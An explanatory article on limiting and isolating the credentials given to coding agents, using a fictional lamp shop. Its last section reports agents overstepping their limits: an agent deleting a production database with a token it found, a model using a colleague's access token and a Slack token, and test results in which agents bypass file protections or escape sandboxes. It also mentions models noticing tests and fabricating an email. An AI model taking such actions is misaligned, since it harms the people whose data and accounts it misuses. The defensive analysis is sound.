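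| Read a file | yes | yes | yes |
| Save a file | yes | yes | yes |
| Delete a file | yes | no | no |
| Delete the bucket | no | yes | no |

A session policy can therefore only take permissions away, so the team can define one role for its agents and narrow it differently for each task. But the policy is optional, and if a script doesn't send one, the credential gets all of the role's permissions. The requester's own permissions don't limit the session either. A developer who can only read files, but can take on a role that allows deleting them, can issue a credential that allows deletion.

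The list of allowed actions also needs some thought. In this example, an agent that can save files but not delete them can still replace every product photo with an empty file, which is much the same as deleting them if the bucket doesn't keep earlier versions. For a disposable copy, it is safer to choose a role that covers only a test bucket and then narrow its permissions.

### GitHub App tokens

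An agent that delivers its fix through GitHub, which hosts code for many companies, needs permission to push code there. Developers often lend it a personal token, which acts in the developer's name. The narrower option is a GitHub App, an integration with its own identity and permissions that a company installs for chosen repositories. GitHub describes how a program obtains a token for it:

1. The program signs a short message with the app's private key to prove that it represents the app.
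2. It looks up the number of the app's installation at the company.
3. It asks GitHub for a token and lists the repositories and permissions it wants.
4. GitHub returns a token that expires after one hour.

For the checkout fix, the request in step 3 could contain:

```json
{
  "repositories": ["lamp-shop"],
  "permissions": {
    "contents": "write",
    "pull_requests": "write"
  }
}
```

With this token, the agent can push code and open a pull request in one private repository. The lists of repositories and permissions are both optional. If the program leaves them out, the token covers every repository and permission that the app has, so even a short-lived token can give broad access.

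Limiting a GitHub token to a list of repositories doesn't fully control where an agent can write. GitHub lets any logged-in user or app open issues in public repositories, as Haulos points out in *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access*.

### Trading a broad token for a narrow one

AWS and GitHub each have their own procedure. OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one program limited access to another, has a general one called token exchange. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines it as a request to an authorization server, the service that issues tokens. The program sends a token it already has and asks for one with a different purpose.

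Suppose a developer at Wickham Lamps has a token that can read and change everything in the shop's order and stock systems. The agent only needs to read orders. A program outside the copy sends the authorization server this request, shown here without the encoding that web forms require:

```text
grant_type = urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
subject_token = (the developer's broad token)
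subject_token_type = urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
resource = https://orders.wickham.example/api
scope = orders:read
```

The `resource` line names the system where the agent will use the new token, and `scope` lists the permitted actions. The authorization server checks the program's identity and the old token, then decides whether to grant the request. If it does, it returns a new token, usually with its lifetime in seconds. The program gives the agent only this new token. In the standard's example, the new token is valid for one minute.

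A request can include several systems and several scopes, but each scope then applies to every system. With `read` and `write` for orders and stock, the token permits all four combinations, even if the agent only needs to read orders and write stock. Two separate exchanges would avoid also granting the rights to write orders and read stock.

Exchanging a broad token for a narrower one doesn't normally cancel the original, so if the broad token is still in the environment file, the agent has both. The authorization server also has to check who is requesting the exchange, because otherwise a thief could trade one stolen token for others.

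The standard also distinguishes two ways of acting for somebody else, impersonation and delegation. With impersonation, the token identifies only the developer to the order system, so nothing shows that an agent made the request. With delegation, the new token can identify both, so the log shows that the agent acted on the developer's behalf. Delegation is the better choice for agents, since a team investigating a deleted order will want to know whether the developer or the agent deleted it.

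### When a credential expires

The lifetimes in official documents are mostly around an hour:

| Credential | Lifetime | When the service checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Lakebase database token | 1 hour | at login |
| AWS role session | 15 minutes to 12 hours, 1 hour by default | at every request |
| Other AWS temporary credentials | 15 minutes to 36 hours, 12 hours by default | at every request |
| GitHub App token | 1 hour | at every request |
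| Postgres password | no expiry unless somebody sets a date | at login |

The AWS limits come from AWS's comparison of its temporary credentials and a post on its security blog. Credentials for a role can last the maximum 12 hours only if an administrator has raised that role's limit to 12 hours. The account's root user can get other kinds of temporary credentials for at most one hour.

The last column shows why an expired credential may still give access. According to Databricks' *About authentication*, Lakebase checks a token's expiry only at login. Suppose an agent receives a one-hour token at 9:00 and opens a database connection at 9:50. After 10:00, new logins with the token fail, but the open connection still works at 10:30 and may still work the next day. Databricks closes connections after 24 hours without activity and may close any connection after three days. An agent that keeps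 its connection open can therefore get about three days of access from a one-hour token.

Ordinary Postgres passwords have the same limitation. A developer can set an expiry date with `VALID UNTIL`, but according to PostgreSQL's manual, it applies only to the password, not to the role. After that date, the role's open connections stay open, and login methods that don't use the password still work. Similarly, resetting a password on Neon blocks the old one only for new connections.

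To end access at once, the team has to close the connections or delete the branch. Neon removes a branch's compute endpoints, the servers that accept its connections, when the branch reaches its expiry date. A Neon administrator can end another role's sessions only if that role isn't an administrator, which is another reason to create the agent's role with `--access`.

AWS works differently because each request carries its credential. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* says that AWS checks permissions on every request, so requests fail once an administrator removes the permissions, although the change may take a few minutes to spread. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes how administrators can also refuse all of a role's credentials issued before a chosen time. This also cuts off everyone else using the role until they request new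 credentials.

### How many keys are live at once

Shorter lifetimes matter more as the number of copies grows. The average number of live keys is the number created per day multiplied by the lifetime in days. If Wickham Lamps makes 40 copies a day and gives each a key that lasts 90 days, then

40 × 90 = 3,600

keys work at any moment once the system has been running for three months. Almost all of them belong to copies that no longer exist. With one-hour keys, the number is

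40 × 1/24 ≈ 1.7,

or about two. If the agents work only during an eight-hour day, about five keys are live during those hours and none at night.

The team could get a similar result with 90-day keys by cancelling each one when it deletes the copy, but somebody has to write that step, and it has to work every time. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) suggests that people often don't cancel old keys. GitGuardian searches public code for credentials and tests whether they work. Of those it had found to be valid in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and over 64% still did in January 2026. Some of these may be unimportant test keys, but one-hour keys would have expired without anyone having to cancel them.

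GitGuardian sells secret detection, so it has an interest in making the problem look large. But the measurement is simple, because it only checks whether a key works.

GitGuardian's figure on AI agents is harder to interpret. In 2025, commits (saved sets of changes) that developers made with Claude Code had a secret-leak rate of 3.2%, compared with 1.5% for all public commits on GitHub. This doesn't show that Claude Code caused the additional leaks, because people who use it may be less experienced or may be building different things, such as new applications that need many keys. GitGuardian reports that 54% of the developers active on GitHub in 2025 had made their first commit that year. The company also warns against treating the gap as a simple failure of the tool, since developers decide what to accept and publish. A fairer comparison would look at the same developers doing similar work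 with and without an agent.

The rate may also count secrets rather than commits, in which case one commit with five keys would count five times. GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in about 1.94 billion public commits, or 1.5 per 100 commits, which matches the baseline. In the year that coding agents became common, the number of new secrets rose by 34% and the number of commits by 43%, so leaks per commit fell slightly overall.

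In November 2025, attackers used packages that developers install to spread malicious software that stole credentials. GitGuardian analysed data from 6,943 of the affected machines and found 33,185 different secrets in 294,842 places, or about nine places per secret on average. More than half of the machines were automated build servers rather than personal computers. Each environment file copied into a worktree adds another place where such software can find the same key, but a key that expired after a one-hour task is useless to an attacker.

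### What expiry doesn't limit

An agent can do a lot of damage with a credential that lasts an hour. With an unrestricted mail key that sends 20 messages a second, it could write to all 40,000 customers in 33 minutes. Reading the customer table takes seconds. A short lifetime mainly protects against people who find the key later, in a transcript, a forgotten worktree or a public commit. Limits on which resources the key can reach and which actions it allows provide most of the protection against the agent's own mistakes.

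A payment test key that never expires can therefore be safer than a live key that lasts 15 minutes. The shop could also combine the two methods by keeping its payment test key in the shared file and issuing separate credentials for the database and the code repository.

### Setup, renewal and services with only broad keys

A shared environment file takes minutes to set up, but short-lived credentials require a program to issue them, a safe place for that program's key and a set of permissions for each kind of task. Lakebase, for example, needs a Postgres role for every identity that logs in with a token, and applications that stay connected need code to fetch new tokens. Its built-in connection pooler, which lets many programs share a few database connections, doesn't accept these tokens. Databricks recommends ordinary passwords for tools that can't renew a credential every hour, though users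 have to turn on password logins in new projects first.

Short-lived credentials still depend on a long-lived secret. In Databricks' instructions for automated access, a team first sets up an account for the program with credentials that last indefinitely, and the program uses them to obtain tokens that last an hour. But the long-lived secret can stay on one well-guarded machine instead of being put in 40 copies a day.

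Existing tools can help issue short-lived credentials. fnox's *GitHub App* describes an open-source program that requests a GitHub token and puts it into an environment variable. The developer can limit the token to certain repositories and permissions. The program also has a duration setting, with a default of 15 minutes, but GitHub's tokens last about an hour regardless of this setting. The program needs the app's private key too, so if it runs on the same laptop as the agent, the team has to make sure the agent can't read the key.

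Tokens can also expire during a long task. If the agent at Wickham Lamps works for three and a half hours with one-hour tokens, it needs four of them. If one expires in the middle of a test run, the agent could mistake the login error for a bug in the shop's code. Boyini (2025), in *How Can We Handle Azure Access Token Rotation / Refresh*, explains that an application using Microsoft's Azure database service can't renew a token inside an open connection, so it has to fetch a new token and connect again. Databricks' sample code for one common Python library does this automatically when a token has less than two minutes left.

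Renewal should happen outside the copy and stop when the task ends. If the copy can renew its own credential without limit, the credential is permanent in practice. Credentials with a longer lifetime need renewing less often, but AWS points out that long sessions make it harder to revoke access.

Many services don't offer keys with limited permissions. The courier company in the example issues one token per customer, and anyone holding it can book collections, cancel them and read every delivery address. A team can't exchange the token or shorten its lifetime unless the courier supports that. Even services with detailed permissions can have some that are broad. Lakebase lets a team define database roles separately for each branch, but its project permissions apply to all branches, so an identity allowed to manage the agent's branch can also manage production.

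A separate account sometimes helps, like the one Willison created at Fly.io. Wickham Lamps could ask the courier for a test account, or replace the courier with a small program that accepts every booking and does nothing. If the agent must contact the courier, the shop can either accept the risk of a broad token in the copy or use a credential proxy.

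## Keeping credentials outside the copy

Wickham Lamps can't limit its courier token, but it can keep the token out of the agent's copy. If the token isn't there, the agent can't print it, commit it to the repository or send it to a stranger, even if the agent is careless, follows hidden instructions or goes looking for keys. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives this as a reason to restrict an agent's environment before relying on the model's good behaviour.

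In an early design of Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for long tasks, the code that Claude wrote ran in the same container as the credentials. Anthropic moved the tokens where that code can't reach them, instead of relying on the obvious fix of limiting what each token could do. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* points out that this fix depends on an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token, and Claude keeps getting more capable.

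### One request through a credential proxy

Every database branch includes the courier's token, so a script overwrites it with a placeholder before the agent gets its branch. The real token stays in a password manager on the developer's machine, where a credential proxy outside the copy can read it. The checkout page needs only the courier's delivery prices, so the developer writes a rule for those. In the format of fnox's *Credential proxy*, it could look like this:

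```toml
[[proxy.rules]]
secret = "COURIER_TOKEN"
placeholder = "courier-placeholder"
domain = "api.courier.example"
header = "authorization"
methods = ["GET"]
paths = ["/prices/**"]
```

When the agent opens the checkout page to test its fix, the request takes this route:

1. The shop's code asks the courier for the price of a delivery to Oxley and sends `courier-placeholder` in place of the token.
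2. The request goes to the proxy. Encryption would normally hide its contents, so the copy has to trust a certificate that lets the proxy decrypt it.
3. The proxy compares the destination, the method and the path with the rule. `GET` is the method for reading something.
4. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token, encrypts the request again and forwards it.
5. The proxy passes the courier's answer back to the copy and records the request in a log.

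Other requests from the same copy fare differently:

| Request | What happens |
|---|---|
| `GET api.courier.example/prices/oxley` | The proxy adds the token and the courier answers |
| `POST api.courier.example/collections` | The proxy doesn't add the token, so the courier won't book a collection |
| `GET unknown.example/` | The proxy refuses the request because no rule covers this site |

Through the proxy, the copy can only look up prices, so the shop gets a restriction that the courier doesn't offer.

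A service might repeat the key in its response, for example in an error message. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a proxy for Docker Sandboxes, which isolate agents on a developer's machine. After inserting a custom secret, the proxy searches the response for that secret and masks it, including in some common encodings. Docker warns that the filter can't recognise every way a service could transform a secret.

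Two groups have tested whether their own systems keep keys hidden. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, examined a vault sold by their employer, Corvic AI. All 16 checks they ran from inside the agent's environment gave the expected result. A request to GitHub succeeded, but the code found no key in its environment variables or in 12 usual file locations. The key also didn't reach three outside services that echo whatever they receive. This small vendor test didn't cover redirects or a compromised destination.

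*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) compares its proxy with two systems that give the agent its key directly. When prompts asked for the key to a web service, both systems disclosed it every time and CapSeal never did. CapSeal added about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request, too little to notice over an internet connection.

### Claude Cowork and its session token

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs the code that Claude writes in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. According to Anthropic, the user's credentials stay in the real computer's password store, the keychain. The virtual machine gets a single-session token with reduced permissions, and revoking it doesn't affect the user's own credentials. A proxy in the virtual machine only forwards requests to Anthropic's API that carry this token.

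Cowork still puts a credential in the copy, but one that is temporary and limited in scope. Managed Agents is closer to the courier example. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes how a developer registers a key along with the sites it may be sent to, while the agent's command-line tools receive only a placeholder. Anthropic also offers an "unrestricted" setting that inserts the key on any site the environment's network rules permit. A team with a long list of permitted sites should avoid that setting, since a key for one site could be sent to any of the others.

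The keychain protects only the credentials stored in it. Cowork makes the folder the user selects available in the virtual machine, so if the developer at Wickham Lamps selects the shop's worktree, the `.env` file and all its keys will be available there too.

Anthropic has also moved part of Cowork out of the virtual machine. The agent loop, which passes messages and results between the model and its tools, originally ran inside it, so Cowork became unusable whenever the machine failed to start. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, the loop, file access, web fetches and local plugin servers now run directly on the user's computer, restricted by the application's own permission system. Shell commands and Claude's code still run in the virtual machine. Cowork's activity doesn't appear in Anthropic's audit logs, so a company that wants a record has to export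 the events separately.

### Codex and secrets for setup only

OpenAI's coding agent Codex can work in a container in OpenAI's cloud. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* distinguishes environment variables, which last for the whole task, from secrets, which only the setup scripts can use. A task runs in this order:

1. Codex creates the container and fetches the code.
2. The setup script runs with internet access and can use the secrets, for example to download a private software package.
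3. Codex removes the secrets.
4. The agent starts work, by default without internet access.

This needs no proxy and no rules about individual requests. Wickham Lamps could use it for a paid design theme that the shop's code needs and that takes a customer's key to download. Once the theme is in the container, the agent no longer needs the key.

Codex removes the secret, but if the setup script has written it into a configuration file, the agent can still read it there. The file may also outlast the task, because Codex keeps a copy of the prepared container for up to 12 hours. On business plans, everyone with access to the environment shares that copy. A setup script can prevent this by deleting any such file before it finishes.

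Setup-only secrets don't work for a program that needs its key while it runs. In *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, a question on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes a Python program that calls several language models and needs their keys for as long as the container runs. Storing the keys as environment variables would make the program work, but the agent could read them.

OpenAI's *Shell* describes domain secrets, where the model gets only a name such as `$API_KEY` and a separate proxy inserts the value only for approved destinations. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* likewise recommends a credential broker for other companies' keys, because agent-generated code can read any secret that a team injects into the environment.

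### GitHub and a second job that acts for the agent

GitHub Agentic Workflows run an agent as part of GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs. In a normal job, every program can access the same credentials. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes how the company separated the agent from those credentials. The agent runs in its own container, where it can read from GitHub but can only propose changes. A proxy holds the key to the language model, and a separate gateway holds the keys to the agent's tools.

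Suppose the agent at Wickham Lamps has a fix that needs a pull request. The agent submits its request in a fixed format, and GitHub stores it until the agent has finished. Other programs then check whether the workflow allows this type of action and whether the agent has exceeded its limit, and they remove secrets and unwanted content from the text. A separate job with write permission opens the pull request only after these steps.

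GitHub's *Safe Outputs* lists a limit for each type of action. By default, an agent can create one issue and one pull request per run and close up to ten pull requests. The same arrangement works for the task trackers Jira and Linear, whose keys are available only to the second job. A team can also run the Jira actions in a preview mode that sends nothing and needs no key.

The agent doesn't learn the result of its request. It gets an identifier confirming that GitHub has recorded the request, and GitHub carries out the action after the agent has stopped. This works for delivering a finished fix, but not for an agent that needs the courier's price to test the checkout page. A request can depend on the success of an earlier one, but GitHub doesn't undo completed actions if a later one fails.

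A separate job also doesn't guarantee that a person looks at the change. GitHub has an experimental option that merges pull requests automatically once they meet the team's conditions. If a merge at Wickham Lamps starts a production deployment, an agent with no keys could change the live shop.

The three designs suit different parts of a task:

| Design | What the agent has while it works | Suitable for |
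|---|---|---|
| Credential proxy | a placeholder that works only through the proxy | web requests during a test |
| Setup-only secrets | no key, only what the setup script left behind | downloading private packages |
| Separate job | a way to propose actions | delivering the result |

A team can combine them, as GitHub does with its proxy for the model's key.

### Misuse without the key

An agent can use a key without seeing it. If Wickham Lamps keeps its live mail key in the proxy and lets the agent send mail, the agent can write to all 40,000 customers, because the proxy will add the key to each request. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary (2026)* points out that even a cooperative agent can go beyond its task because the credential allows it.

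Security researchers call a related problem the confused deputy. A program uses authority given by one party to serve another because it can't distinguish between their requests. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents (2026)*, a user asks an agent to summarise invoices, and an email contains text requesting a payment. The payment service can check that the caller has a valid credential, but not whether the request came from the user or the email.

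Kenney and colleagues rated eight threats by likelihood and impact, with a maximum score of 25, before and after adding their vault. The score for a key pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. Still, the smaller reduction for excess permissions makes sense, because a token with write access keeps that access when a proxy adds it to a request.

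Defenders of the approach reply that the proxy is also the right place to restrict actions. Jin and colleagues designed CapSeal to check the method, site and path of a request, then the structure of its contents. For the shop's mail service, the permitted structure could be:

```json
{
  "properties": {
    "to": { "enum": ["order-tests@wickham.example"] },
    "subject": { "type": "string" },
    "text": { "type": "string" }
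  }
}
```

The agent can choose the subject and text, but the only possible recipient is the shop's test mailbox. This format rejects unlisted fields, so the agent can't cc a customer either. CapSeal can also limit the number of calls. *SUDP (2026)* sets a stricter goal. An agent should be able to trigger an operation its user has authorised without gaining the ability to repeat it.

Writing good rules takes knowledge of each service. fnox's sample rule for GitHub allows `GET`, `POST` and `PATCH` requests for all of one account's repositories. It leaves out `DELETE`, but a `PATCH` request can still make a repository public if the token has administrator rights. Anthropic advises treating permission to reach a site as permission to do everything that the site can do.

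There is little evidence on how well such rules work. In CapSeal's tests, no agent managed an unauthorised action, even with the two systems that held their keys directly. The tests therefore give stronger support to the claim that CapSeal hides keys than to the claim that it prevents misuse.

Rules also can't account for an action's purpose. A request for a correct refund looks the same as a request for a mistaken one. Kenney and colleagues recommend human approval for transfers, deletions, bulk exports and changes to production. Human approval probably works only if such requests are rare. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as the prompts multiplied.

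### Programs that need the key itself

A proxy can only replace a placeholder it finds. Docker's proxy replaces custom secrets only in a request's headers, the lines before the content, so services that require the key in the content need another solution. Kenney and colleagues ran into a similar problem when their vault put a key in a header but an economic data service required it in the web address. The request failed without exposing the key.

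Some keys are never sent over the network. Programs that use AWS sign each request with a secret key and send only the signature, so the proxy has to do the signing. The shop's application may also use a secret to check that an incoming webhook comes from the payment company. This check runs inside the copy, where a placeholder would give the wrong result, so the shop can put the payment company's test secret there instead.

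Other programs bypass the proxy by accident. Anthropic notes that most tools follow the standard proxy settings, but Node.js's built-in `fetch()`, which many web applications use, ignores them by default. The shop's request would then go straight to the courier, which would reject the placeholder. To fix this, the developer can change a setting in newer versions of Node.js or redirect all network traffic to the proxy.

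Developers also use SSH, which relies on private keys, to log in to servers and push code. Docker keeps these keys on the host and lets programs in the copy request signatures, so they can use a key but can't copy it. Jin and colleagues consider this too permissive because a program that can request signatures can still do much of what the key allows. In CapSeal, the proxy runs the remote command itself, but only if the command matches an approved pattern and the server proves its identity. Jin and colleagues concede that existing workflows would have to change.

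A database is the hardest case for a proxy that handles only web requests, because the application logs in to Postgres over a different kind of connection. Anthropic suggests giving the agent a tool that passes its queries to a program outside the copy, which logs in to the database. This works for the agent's own queries but not for the checkout page, which opens its own database connection.

Wickham Lamps would do better to put a real password in the copy, as long as it gives access only to the agent's own branch. Defenders of the proxy can accept this, and their own systems make similar exceptions. In OpenAI's design, the agent's code can read one key, which only lets the environment connect to OpenAI. The aim is then to keep out every key that would be useful elsewhere.

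### Securing the proxy

A credential proxy puts a team's most valuable keys in one program, and Jin and colleagues call theirs a high-value target. A team that writes its own proxy also risks introducing weaknesses. Anthropic reports that the established isolation software in its products was dependable and that the weaknesses were in components it had built around that software, including a custom proxy.

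Teams can use established programs here too. Anthropic suggests Envoy, a widely used proxy with a built-in function for adding credentials. The scripts around the proxy also need protection. For example, Docker's proxy can fetch a key by running a command on the host, and Docker tells users to keep that command's program and configuration outside any folder the sandbox can write to. Otherwise an agent could alter a program that handles real keys.

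The proxy also has to identify which copy is calling. Suppose one agent at Wickham Lamps may look up courier prices and another may book collections. If the proxy relied on a name in the request, the first agent could give the second one's name and use its permissions. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, the platform attaches the agent's identity to each call, and the agent can't change it. If the proxy can't establish the identity or load the rules, it refuses the request. A fault in the proxy then interrupts the agent's work but doesn't release a key.

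Without a proxy, the keys are usually stored in many places. *Caging the Agents (2026)* describes a healthcare deployment where an audit found credentials in shell start-up files, in `.env` files and in configuration files that any user of the machine could read. In the new design, a separate container next to each agent holds the keys and limits the rate, size and destination of requests. An intruder who takes over the agent can send requests within those limits but doesn't get the keys.

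Logs help a team reconstruct what an agent did. GitHub records activity at the firewall, the model proxy and the tool gateway because an agent without secrets can still use its tools in unintended ways. But Anthropic notes that if hidden instructions lead an agent to misuse a service it is allowed to call, the log contains only a successful, authorised request.

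## Whether agents use credentials that were not meant for them

Issuing a key for each copy or keeping keys behind a proxy takes work, and the benefit depends partly on what agents do with keys they happen to find. Suppose the agent at Wickham Lamps tries to log in to its database branch and Postgres rejects the password. The agent finds the production password in an old environment file in the main checkout. It can ask the developer for a working login or try the production password.

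If agents reliably asked before using a credential that was not meant for them, a stray key in a copy would matter much less. A team could link the developer's environment file into every worktree, as Atomic Object does, and worry mainly about thieves and hidden instructions. But if agents often try such keys, the team has to assume that an agent may use any credential it can read.

### The PocketOS deletion

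PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday, April 24, 2026, an agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment. It was the agent built into the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what happened:

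1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway.
3. It went looking for a key and found a Railway token in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
4. It sent Railway a single request with that token, which deleted the production database and the backups stored in the same volume.

The deletion, which nobody had asked for, took nine seconds. When people arrived to pick up rental cars on Saturday morning, PocketOS's customers had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping reconstruct the missing reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

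PocketOS and Railway disagree about the token. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains with Railway's command-line tool. He writes that nothing in the process warned him it could also delete volumes, and that Railway's tokens can't be limited by action, environment or resource. Railway's side comes from Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, who writes that this token had account-wide scope, the broadest available, and that narrower kinds existed:

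| Kind of access | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Account token | everything in the account, in every workspace the user belongs to |
| Workspace token | one workspace |
| Project token | one project, or a single environment in it |
| OAuth | the permissions that a user grants to an outside application |

Abdelwahab concedes that the token-creation process didn't make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

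Both accounts may be partly right. The three kinds of token differ in how much of an account they cover, while Crane complained that a token for managing domains could also delete data. If PocketOS needed to manage the live service's domains, a project token for the production environment might still have been able to delete the production volume. A token for the staging environment would have been safer for production, but it could not have managed the live domains.

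Crane wrote his account a little over 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway couldn't yet tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway later recovered all of it, so his statement that three months of reservations were gone is out of date. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps offsite backups for disasters even if a customer hasn't set up any, and the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard.

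Before the incident, customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion they made in Railway's dashboard, but deletions through its API took effect immediately. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to API deletions too, and it also delays deleting the backups. If Railway had done this earlier, PocketOS would probably have had only a short outage. But the delay wouldn't help if an agent used a key it had found to read customer records or send emails.

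When Crane asked the agent to explain, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it said it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but it is no more reliable as evidence than the Replit agent's explanation. One of the rules it quoted prohibited destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them. A request to Railway isn't a Git command, so the rule didn't literally cover the deletion. Crane concludes that such rules are only advice to the model, and that token permissions and the API have to enforce the limits.

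### What Anthropic saw in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic had described similar behaviour in the same model more than two months earlier. Its *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with Claude Opus 4.6, includes two cases from internal use before release.

In one case, an employee asked the model to open a pull request on GitHub, but the model wasn't logged in. It searched an internal system, found a misplaced personal access token and used it. According to Anthropic, the model was aware that the token belonged to somebody else. This is the clearest documented example of an agent using a credential that was not meant for it, because the model could have asked the employee to log in.

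The other case is less clear-cut. The model needed to search Anthropic's internal knowledge base but had no tool for it. It found a Slack token on the computer where it was running and used it to ask a chatbot a question in a public channel, from its user's account. The model was working for that user, and staff had deliberately given the model broad permissions. But the user hadn't agreed to post anything, and colleagues would have thought the user wrote the message.

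To look for more such cases, Anthropic had another model check about 10% of Opus 4.6's actions in internal coding work. It found "occasional" incidents, including more aggressive attempts to obtain tokens. The two cases therefore weren't the only ones, but "occasional" is too vague to give a rate.

Anthropic also tested the model on tasks in graphical applications where it had made the intended solution impossible and added an obviously unwanted shortcut, such as credentials that would get past a login page. Opus 4.6 was slightly less likely than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, to take the most blatant shortcuts, but it used other unapproved workarounds more often than earlier models did. For example, when it had to forward an email that didn't exist, it sometimes wrote one from invented information and sent it. It kept using workarounds even when its instructions discouraged them.

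A model can therefore get better at resisting planted credentials while getting worse at stopping when it meets an obstacle. Failure to stop seems closer to what happened at PocketOS, where the agent decided to delete a volume before it looked for a key. Anthropic found that better instructions reduced some of this excess initiative in coding tasks, and it changed Claude Code accordingly.

### Newer tests

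The most direct measurement comes from Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. Because a model may behave better than usual when a situation looks like a test, they started from recordings of 100 real coding sessions in public repositories. They cut each recording at a suitable point and had a second model, the auditor, continue it by playing the user and producing the results of the agent's commands.

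In one of Lim and Neo's three scenarios, the user asks the agent to push its code and open a pull request. The service rejects the agent's own credential, but a nearby file contains a working one that belongs to a named colleague. Lim and Neo ran this scenario 100 times with each of three models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Terra). The agent used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of each model's 100 runs, most often with DeepSeek V4 Pro. With only 100 runs per model, the differences could be due to chance. Six uses in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 12%.

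The models often acknowledged that the credential came from another account. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro reasoned that switching to the account of a colleague named Victoria might be risky, then switched anyway and opened the pull request. The simulated user objected that the work now appeared under Victoria's name and asked whether the agent could close the request or the user should do it later. The agent used Victoria's account again to close it.

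The rates probably understate how often agents use a credential once they have seen it. Lim and Neo found that in some runs the agent never ran a command that would have revealed the colleague's credential. If the agent saw it in only 50 of the 100 runs, for example, six uses would be a rate of 12% rather than 6%. The test included no Claude model, and the agents worked with simulated command results, not a real repository.

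Another of Lim and Neo's scenarios suggests that clear rules stop some models from bypassing protections. When a file was write-protected, the agents got around the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 runs. After Lim and Neo added a project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely, but Kimi K3 still got around the protection in 13 runs. They didn't repeat the credential scenario with such a rule, so it is unclear whether "never use another person's key" would work as well.

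Anthropic has tested its newer models in a harsher setting. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. The model could solve most of them only by escaping. The figures show how often each model used credentials or files that Anthropic had placed outside the sandbox:

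| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The result for Mythos 5.2 is also relevant to Claude Fable 5.2, which far more people can use. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards.

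The fall from 39% to 3.1% is too large to be chance with this many scenarios. But the test combines credentials with ordinary files, so the rate for credentials alone may differ. The test also puts the model under unusual pressure, since giving up is often the only acceptable outcome. An agent fixing a checkout bug can usually finish without breaking any rules, so its rate could well be lower.

OpenAI reports that, in realistic browsing and office settings, GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to take harmful actions such as making unauthorised transactions, gaining excessive access or getting around controls. This is consistent with Anthropic's results. But the comparison covers several kinds of behaviour, so a team can't use it to estimate how often the model would use a colleague's token.

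Both companies' results are harder to trust because the models increasingly suspect they are being tested. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that Astra also mentioned much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol that it was being evaluated. Astra writes down less of its reasoning than its predecessors did, so it may have noticed more tests than it mentioned.

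Lim and Neo had less trouble with models suspecting a test. In all 900 runs of their three scenarios, no model said it was in a test, and only five raised the possibility. A model may suspect a test without mentioning it, but real sessions seem to be a better starting point for scenarios than invented ones.

### From rates to incidents

The anecdotes from PocketOS and Anthropic show that capable agents sometimes use keys that weren't meant for them. We can't work out how often from them, because nobody counted the times when an agent found such a key and left it alone. The tests give rates, but these measure different things, so the denominator of each rate matters.

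Anthropic reports that in its monitoring of Mythos 5.1, certain unwanted actions aimed at finishing the user's task occurred in fewer than 0.01% of model responses. The same model used credentials or files outside the sandbox in 21% of scenarios. Both figures can be true because most responses in ordinary work involve no obstacle and no stray key. If an agent came across a key in one response out of 20,000 and used it every time, the rate per response would be 0.005%.

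For a team, the useful figure is the rate per encounter, meaning each time an agent is stuck and can see a key that would help. Suppose Wickham Lamps makes 40 copies a day and one in 20 leads to such an encounter. That is two encounters a day, with these results:

| Chance that the agent uses the key | Average time between uses |
|---|---|
| 6% | 8 days |
| 3% | 17 days |
| 1% | 50 days |
| 0.1% | 500 days |

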